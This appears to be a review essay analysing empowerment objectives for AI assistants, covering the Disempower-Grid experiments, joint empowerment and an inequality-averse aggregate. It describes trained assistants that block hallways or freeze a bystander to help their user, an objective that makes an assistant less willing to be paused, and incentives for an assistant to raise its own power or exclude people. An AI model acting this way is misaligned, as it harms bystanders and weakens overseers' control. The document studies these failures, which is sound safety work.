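Both versions calculate empowerment as if people moved at random, because the assistant doesn't know how they will behave. The result is a lower bound on maximized empowerment. Yang and colleagues call it a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it would overestimate the effective empowerment of a person who always takes the same route.

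The revised paper uses grids of five by five cells and a horizon of three steps. Its estimate of a person's empowerment varies only their first action, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. This estimate captures much less than the person could do. On an open grid without edges, someone who moves one cell in any of four directions at each of three steps can end up in 16 different cells, which gives 4 bits of empowerment. If they choose only the first move and the next two are random, that move carries about 0.62 bits of information about where they end up.

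The estimate therefore depends mostly on how freely someone can move right now, and a blocked hallway a few cells away barely affects it. It also assumes that an assistant standing in a doorway will probably move away, even when the assistant is going to stay there permanently.

### Four hand-built grids

The researchers named their set of environments Disempower-Grid and have published the code. In the first version's four example grids, a simulated user and bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so neither has to lose for the other to succeed. They can't walk through each other or move the boxes in their way.

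In two of the grids, the assistant is a robot that moves around and shifts boxes next to it, and both people must touch a key before they go to the star. The robot can push and pull boxes in one of these grids but only push them in the other. In the other two grids, the assistant has no body and can move any box to a free neighbouring cell. In one of those, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

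The researchers first trained the user and the bystander alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed both people's behaviour and trained a new assistant that did not know anyone's goal. They tried four rewards: an estimate of the mutual information between the user's actions and later states, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, and two of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures of choice, discrete and entropic. The bystander lost a statistically significant amount of empowerment with every reward in every grid.

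In the grid with pushing and pulling, the bystander started out better off than the user, who was trapped in a corner. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, where it blocked the hallway the bystander needed. According to the paper, stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no reason to.

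An assistant that could only push boxes was less useful to the user but did about as much harm to the bystander. Limiting what an assistant can do therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer for other people. The assistant that could freeze the bystander learned to do so increasingly often during training, even though the bystander wasn't part of its reward.

The agreement between the four rewards is less impressive because all four use simulations in which the user moves at random, and three of them are nearly identical when actions have predictable results.

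The researchers then moved the key and the stars in the grid that allowed pushing and pulling, which gave 110 variations. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. The results show that the problem doesn't require the user and the bystander to have conflicting goals, but not how common it is in other layouts, because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

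### A hundred layouts for each kind of assistant

The revised paper generates 100 layouts for each set of abilities. It also adds an assistant that infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
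| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For pushing and pulling, the rate for empowerment fell from 96% in variations of one layout to 56% in generated ones.

The first version presented the problem as a weakness of objectives that ignore goals. The new comparison doesn't support that, because goal inference has the higher rate in every row. With 100 layouts each, the differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. The paper's new title, which mentions assisting instead of empowering, fits these results better.

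The revised paper describes four ways in which the bystander loses out:

- The assistant or a box occupies the bystander's goal.
- The assistant creates a bottleneck, for example by clearing a box from the user's path into the bystander's.
- The bystander ends up enclosed by boxes.
- The assistant freezes the bystander.

Losing a cell and being frozen affect the measure very differently. Someone who can reach ten cells and loses only the one they wanted loses log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, of empowerment but all of their reward. D can therefore be small even when a bystander with one particular goal suffers a serious loss. By contrast, a four-step freeze outlasts a three-step horizon, so a person who has just been frozen has zero empowerment, even though they can carry on a moment later.

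### Why the empowerment assistant seldom freezes anyone

The largest gap in the table is in the last row, and it probably depends largely on how each assistant expects the bystander to move.

Suppose the user can step left, step right or stay put, and chooses each equally often. The bystander is next to the cell on the user's right and will reach it first if they move there. The table compares the value of freezing under two assumptions about the bystander.

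| Assumption about the bystander | User's bits if the bystander can move | User's bits if the bystander is frozen | Gain from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the right-hand cell one time in four | 1.28 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Always enters the right-hand cell | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.67 |

If the bystander is heading through that cell to a star, freezing them actually increases the user's empowerment by 0.67 bits. An assistant that assumes the bystander moves at random estimates less than half that gain. It estimates no gain if the bystander is too far away to meet the user within three steps. An assistant that tries to get the user to an inferred goal has more to gain from removing a bystander who is in the way, and its reward doesn't penalize doing so.

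The low rate is therefore partly a side effect of predicting the bystander crudely. A more accurate model of the bystander would make the empowerment assistant better at helping its user, but could also make it freeze people more often. Crude prediction doesn't remove the incentive entirely, since the assistant in the hand-built grid still learned to freeze the bystander.

### What a coin toss would give

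An assistant that ignored the bystander, and was as likely to help them as to hurt them, would disempower them in about half the layouts, because any fall in their empowerment counts. The rates for empowerment are 43%, 56%, 31% and 27%. With 100 layouts, each has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the first two are consistent with one half and the other two are well below it. For goal inference, only 61% and 96% are clearly above one half.

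The comparison with 50% assumes that the bystander's empowerment nearly always changes at least slightly. If it stayed exactly the same in 40% of layouts and rose as often as it fell in the rest, the rate would be 30%, close to the figures for the two assistants without bodies. Publishing the size of each change alongside the rates would show whether this happened.

The researchers generated the layouts in a way that makes harm more likely. The user starts where boxes can trap them, while any spare boxes are off the bystander's path. The assistant therefore has plenty of reason to move boxes, and a bystander whose path is already clear has more to lose than to gain when it does. This is sensible for a test meant to provoke a problem, but the rates can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would get in people's way in ordinary homes.

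The random reference assistant has the opposite effect on the last row, because it sometimes freezes the bystander. As an invented example, if one in 18 of its actions is a freeze that lasts four steps, the bystander spends about 18% of the time frozen. A trained assistant that never froze anyone would look good by comparison. A random assistant may also free an enclosed bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that merely ignores the bystander can look harmful. Comparing both with an assistant that does nothing would help distinguish harm from a lack of help.

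The simulated people also can't adapt to the trained assistant. A real bystander might find another way round, move the box or complain to the user. These responses would probably reduce the harm in a shared kitchen, where everyone can talk, but they would help much less if a software agent had taken the last appointment and nobody knew why.

The first version left formalizing the conditions under which an assistant disempowers a bystander to future work. The revised paper adds such a result, Theorem 4.3, but it largely restates the definition. The trained assistant makes some states more frequent and others less frequent than the reference assistant does, which gives the bystander more control at some moments and less at others. Under the theorem, the bystander loses overall if the losses outweigh the gains. Anyone who knows enough about the two assistants to check this condition could calculate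 D directly. A theorem that started with the floor plan and the assistant's abilities would be more useful to a designer.

The hand-built grids are good evidence that an assistant can learn to restrict a bystander as a side effect of helping someone else, but the generated layouts don't show that empowerment tends to do this in general. Testing 1,000 layouts would take about 15 hours on a single graphics card for each objective, because training all three agents takes 55 seconds per layout.

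### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's:

R = 𝓔_U + 𝓔_B

Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and credit the approach to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). That paper uses the name for a different quantity, which treats all the agents as a single organism and is the capacity of the channel from their combined actions to the next state.

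Suppose two people each have a switch, and a lamp lights when exactly one of the switches is on. If both set their switches at random, neither switch alone carries any information about the lamp, so the sum of the two people's effective empowerment is 0. Together the switches determine whether the lamp lights, so the group measure, which is the capacity of the pair, is 1 bit and includes the joint control that the sum omits.

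Neither measure depends on how evenly people share control. One person with 4 bits and another with none score the same as two people with 2 bits each, provided those two control separate things. If the group included the assistant, the assistant could raise the group measure by increasing its own control.

Van der Heiden and colleagues tested their version on teams of artificial agents that all received the same task reward. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They succeeded in 80.5% of episodes after training with a standard method for teams, and in 95.9% with the empowerment term added. The collision rate dropped from 53.3% to 13.3%.

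In a driving simulator, three cars trained with the extra term gave way to one another earlier. Their collision rate fell from 12.7% to 5.6% on roads with junctions, and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles. This is probably because the term is low wherever the agents have little room to manoeuvre. These teams had no user or bystander, and all their members learned together. The paper leaves cooperation with unfamiliar partners, such as people, to future work.

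In Disempower-Grid, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. This worked better than they had expected, since they had thought it wouldn't fully solve the problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the variations and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. Where it rose, it ended up about 2.1% above the level with a random assistant, and elsewhere it was about 0.6% below that level.

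(The paper's appendix gives the split the other way round, with a rise in 51 variations and a fall in 55. At least one of the two passages must be wrong. In both, the bystander did significantly better than with an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment.)

Across the 106 variations, the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the original assistant, but the user's was significantly lower. In the original layout, the user still did better than with a random assistant, so the assistant still helped, though less effectively. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a conference abstract by the same researchers, describes extensions that let an assistant empower one person without harming another, but it doesn't mention any loss to the user.

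Some of this loss might be avoidable. Joint empowerment stops the assistant from harming the bystander, but it also makes the bystander a second user. In the following invented example, the user and the bystander each have 2 bits of empowerment before the assistant acts.

| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the user by pushing a box into the hallway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
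| Frees the user by stepping aside | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Spends its time opening doors for the bystander | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment gets the same reward for pushing the box as for stepping aside. If it is rewarded for joint empowerment instead, it opens doors for the bystander and doesn't help the user. It would step aside if it maximized the user's empowerment using only actions that left the bystander with at least 2 bits of empowerment.

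The user's share shrinks as bystanders are added: with ten, the user's empowerment is one of eleven equally weighted terms, and the assistant behaves more like a public service than a personal helper. Yang and colleagues add that the assistant would need to know what actions every bystander can take, which may be unrealistic. They suggest combining empowerment with inferences about people's general goals or about social norms.

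### Protecting the person with the least power

A plain sum also allows the assistant to take control from one person whenever someone else gains more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines people's power in a way that makes this harder:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum runs over all the people involved. *I* is each person's goal-based power in bits, as defined earlier, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality.

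Someone with *I* bits can reliably attain about 2^*I* goals, so when ξ = 1, each person adds one divided by that number to the total. Someone who can attain 8 goals adds 1/8, and someone who can attain 2 adds 1/2. The minus sign turns a large total into a low score, so the people who can attain the fewest goals affect the score most.

Suppose the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 2. The total is 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375, and P is 1.42. The assistant can change this situation in one of three ways.

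| Situation | User | Bystander | Sum of bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.42 |
| The user gains two bits and the bystander loses one | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| The user gains one bit | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.68 |
| The bystander gains one bit | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |

All three changes are equally good under a plain sum. An assistant that maximizes P rejects the first because it would lower P. It accepts the second if no other change is available. If it can also make the third, it helps the bystander instead of its user.

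This preference grows as the user becomes more powerful. When the user has 3 bits and the bystander 2, a small gain for the bystander counts twice as much as the same gain for the user. At 5 bits and 1 bit, it counts 16 times as much. The formula suits an assistant that works for everyone in a building, but someone who paid for a personal assistant might not expect it to work mostly for the neighbours.

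Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. It must treat everyone alike, and each person's power must contribute separately. Its ranking of situations must stay the same if everyone has to wait equally longer for their goals. A plain sum of bits would meet these conditions.

A further requirement rules out the plain sum. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the score, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. One can instead require that no gain for one person, however large, can make up for certain losses to someone equally powerful. Either requirement leads to the exponential form. The logarithm makes a single person's power add up across unrelated situations.

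In the example where the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 2, the bystander can't drop below about 1.42 bits without lowering P, however much power the user gains. But P can still rise when the bystander loses less than that. If the user rises to 4 bits and the bystander falls to 1.7, P goes from 1.42 to 1.43. The bystander would count as disempowered by Yang and colleagues' definition if the reference assistant had left things as they were.

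### How firm the protection is

The paper proves a more general limit. Suppose several people have 1 bit each, and the assistant could take that last bit from one of them. Gains for *k* of the others can never make up for this, however large they are, if

*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

| ξ | Number of other people whose gains can't justify taking someone's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

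With ξ = 1, a person's last bit is protected against the gains of one other person, but not against the combined gains of two. If three people have 1 bit each, the total is 1.5. Taking away one person's bit raises that person's term from 1/2 to 1. If the other two then rise above 2 bits each, their terms add up to less than 1/2 and the new total is below 1.5, so the assistant would go ahead. Protecting a person's last bit against the combined gains of a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

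Raising ξ also makes the assistant less willing to be paused. In the recalculated two-button model, with η = 1 and an assistant that adds 3 bits, raising ξ from 1 to 2 lowers the highest acceptable chance of a pause from 14% to about 4.8% per step.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this degree of inequality aversion might seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that every individual has certain minimal rights. But this protection, unlike a typical right, lapses once enough other people would benefit from violating it.

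Inequality aversion doesn't always lead to equal shares either. The paper predicts that an assistant dividing a resource between two people will prefer an equal split, unless larger shares are disproportionately useful. Suppose two people with no power could share a tool. Either would gain 1 bit from having it all the time, but only 0.1 bits from having it half the time. With ξ = 1, P is −0.58 if one person gets the tool and −0.90 if they share it, so the assistant gives it to one of them. Taking turns by the month might avoid the problem, but the assistant would have to plan far enough ahead to recognize that.

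### A limit instead of a target

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests, in an appendix, using the aggregate as a constraint on an assistant that serves one person. The assistant could take only actions that leave people's long-term prospects, by this measure, at least as good as if their combined power stayed at its present level forever. Within that limit, it could help its user freely, for example by learning what the user wants.

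This addresses the main drawback of joint empowerment. In the example with four situations, giving the user the extra bit would raise P from 1.42 to 1.68, so the assistant could do that and wouldn't have to help the bystander instead. It still couldn't take a bit from the bystander to give the user two.

The constraint applies to everyone's power combined, so it still allows an action that slightly reduces the bystander's power if the user gains enough. A separate limit for each person would prevent this, but it would also give every bystander something like a veto. For example, an assistant that couldn't reduce anyone's options at all couldn't book the last meeting room, because other people could no longer book it.

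Heitzig and Potham also warn that a constraint of this kind might be impossible to meet. If a storm is about to cut off the power supply, every available action may leave people with fewer options than they have now. The assistant would then need a rule for choosing among forbidden actions. The constraint could instead compare each action with what would happen if the assistant did nothing. This would avoid the problem, but it would also allow the assistant to stand by while things got worse.

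No experiment has yet tested the aggregate on more than one person. The grid with the key and the locked door had only one simulated human. Disempower-Grid would be convenient for a first test, since it already contains two people and a joint objective for comparison.

### Who is in the sum

The aggregate protects only the people it includes. Adding a person to the sum lowers P unless that person is infinitely powerful. If a visitor with 3 bits joins the user with 3 bits and the bystander with 2, P drops from 1.42 to 1. An assistant that counts only the people in the building would therefore prefer the visitor to stay outside. It would also have a reason to get rid of the bystander, because P would rise to 3 if only the user were counted.

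A fixed list of people removes this incentive, as long as anyone who leaves or dies stays on it. A bystander with no power left would then add 1 to the total, and P would fall to about −0.17. But someone has to draw up the list, and it gives no guidance about people who aren't born yet. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, and disputes about who counts as human, once such a system operates on a large scale.

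The user can also restrict the bystander. An assistant might give the user a key without blocking anyone's path, and the user might then lock the bystander out. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that follows their objective to be especially careful with tools that people could use to harm others. But they don't analyse how much power one person has over another, and the experiments with boxes include no such tools.

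Joint empowerment, as Yang and colleagues use it, and P both leave out the assistant's own empowerment, and none of the experiments with bystanders measured it. Suppose the assistant takes over a machine that nobody was using, which raises the user's empowerment from three bits to four and the assistant's by ten bits. P rises to 1.68, as it would if the assistant had gained nothing.

Adding the assistant to the sum would make this worse. A weak member lowers P and a strong one hardly affects it, so the assistant would have a reason to increase its own power. With the user at 3 bits, the bystander at 2 and the assistant at 1, P would be 0.19. If the assistant raised itself to 5 bits, P would rise to 1.30, even if neither person gained anything. To discourage this, designers would need a separate penalty, or a limit on the assistant's power relative to that of the people around it. Heitzig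 and Potham mention that P could help people reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI, but their objective doesn't use it for that.
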